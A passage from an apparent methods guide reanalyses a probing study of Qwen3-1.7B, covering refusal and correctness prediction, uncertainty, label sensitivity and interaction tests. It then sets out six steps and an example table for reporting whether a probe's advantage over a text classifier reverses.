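The deficit is also only about four questions, or 2.5% of 153. Kazei gives no interval for it, but even if the two predictors disagreed on only those four questions, with the baseline right every time, the one-sided p-value would be 0.06. If they disagreed as often as their error rates allow, the standard error would be 4.9 points and the p-value about 0.30. The Gail and Simon test would not find a reversal in either case. When Kazei balanced correct and incorrect answers in 30 random subsamples, the deficit on obscure questions became an average lead of 0.95 points, with a range from −2.05 to 6.90.

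The lead for refusals is better supported. It is about 41 of 549 questions, and its standard error can't exceed 2.3 points if the questions are independent. But the questions come from 21 templated files, and near-duplicates could fall on both sides of a split, so the true uncertainty may be larger. Choosing the best of 29 layers also inflates the lead slightly. With shuffled labels, the equivalent margin for correctness averaged 0.6 points and exceeded 1.3 points only 5% of the time.

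An interaction test needs two sets of questions that don't overlap. All the refusals concerned events after the model's training cutoff, while the obscure questions concerned earlier facts. On the later questions alone, the probe led its baseline by 9.6 points for refusals. On the obscure questions it trailed by 2.5 points, a difference of 12.1 points. The largest possible standard errors give z = 2.1, so the two results probably differ, if we can treat the questions as independent. The comparison doesn't show why, because the task, subset and baseline all differ.

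The results also depend on the labels. In the main analysis, Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers. With labels from a second grader that had web search, the probe's lead over word counts fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correctness. Both leads stayed positive, but the larger one was now for correctness. Kazei's data therefore support a probe advantage over simple text features for predicting refusals in this model, but they don't establish that the sign reverses on obscure questions, or even that the advantage is larger for refusals than for correctness.

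### How to write up the result

Six steps cover most of what a reader needs in order to judge a reversal.

1. Before scoring anything, write down the order of subtraction, which decision counts as positive, and how to fix the direction of each score.
2. List the planned conditions and report all of them, with the number of cases, both scores, Δ and its interval. Include any condition that failed to produce a usable result.
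3. Mark every condition added after seeing results as exploratory.
4. Report the difference between conditions with its own interval.
5. Call the result a reversal only if a test for opposite effects supports it. Otherwise, say that the sign in the weaker condition is unresolved.
6. State the comparator, the cut-off and the access regime in the conclusion itself, along with the conditions under which the advantage held.

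A completed table for the tool-call example might look like this. Both predictors use text up to the last prompt token and train on the same labelled cases. Accuracy is in per cent, and Δ is the probe's accuracy minus the text classifier's, in percentage points.

| Condition | Status | Cases (tool called) | Probe | Text classifier | Δ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool offered | Planned | 400 (188) | 82.0 | 76.0 | 6.0 (1.1 to 10.9) |
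| Several tools offered | Planned | 400 (211) | 75.0 | 78.0 | −3.0 (−7.9 to 1.9) |
| Difference between the two | Planned | 800 | | | 9.0 (2.1 to 15.9) |
| Average, equal weights | Planned | 800 | | | 1.5 (−2.0 to 5.0) |
| Several tools, prompt over 1,000 tokens | Exploratory | 120 (70) | 70.0 | 78.3 | −8.3 (−18.0 to 1.4) |

The exploratory row is part of the second condition, so it isn't independent evidence for a reversal. The abstract could then report the result in one sentence:

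> When the prompt offered one tool, a linear probe at the last prompt token predicted tool calls more accurately than a text classifier trained on the same cases, by 6.0 points (95% interval 1.1 to 10.9). With several tools, the probe's advantage was 9.0 points smaller (2.1 to 15.9). The estimate then favoured the text classifier, but its sign is unresolved (−3.0 points, −7.9 to 1.9). A Gail–Simon test for a change of sign gave p = 0.12.
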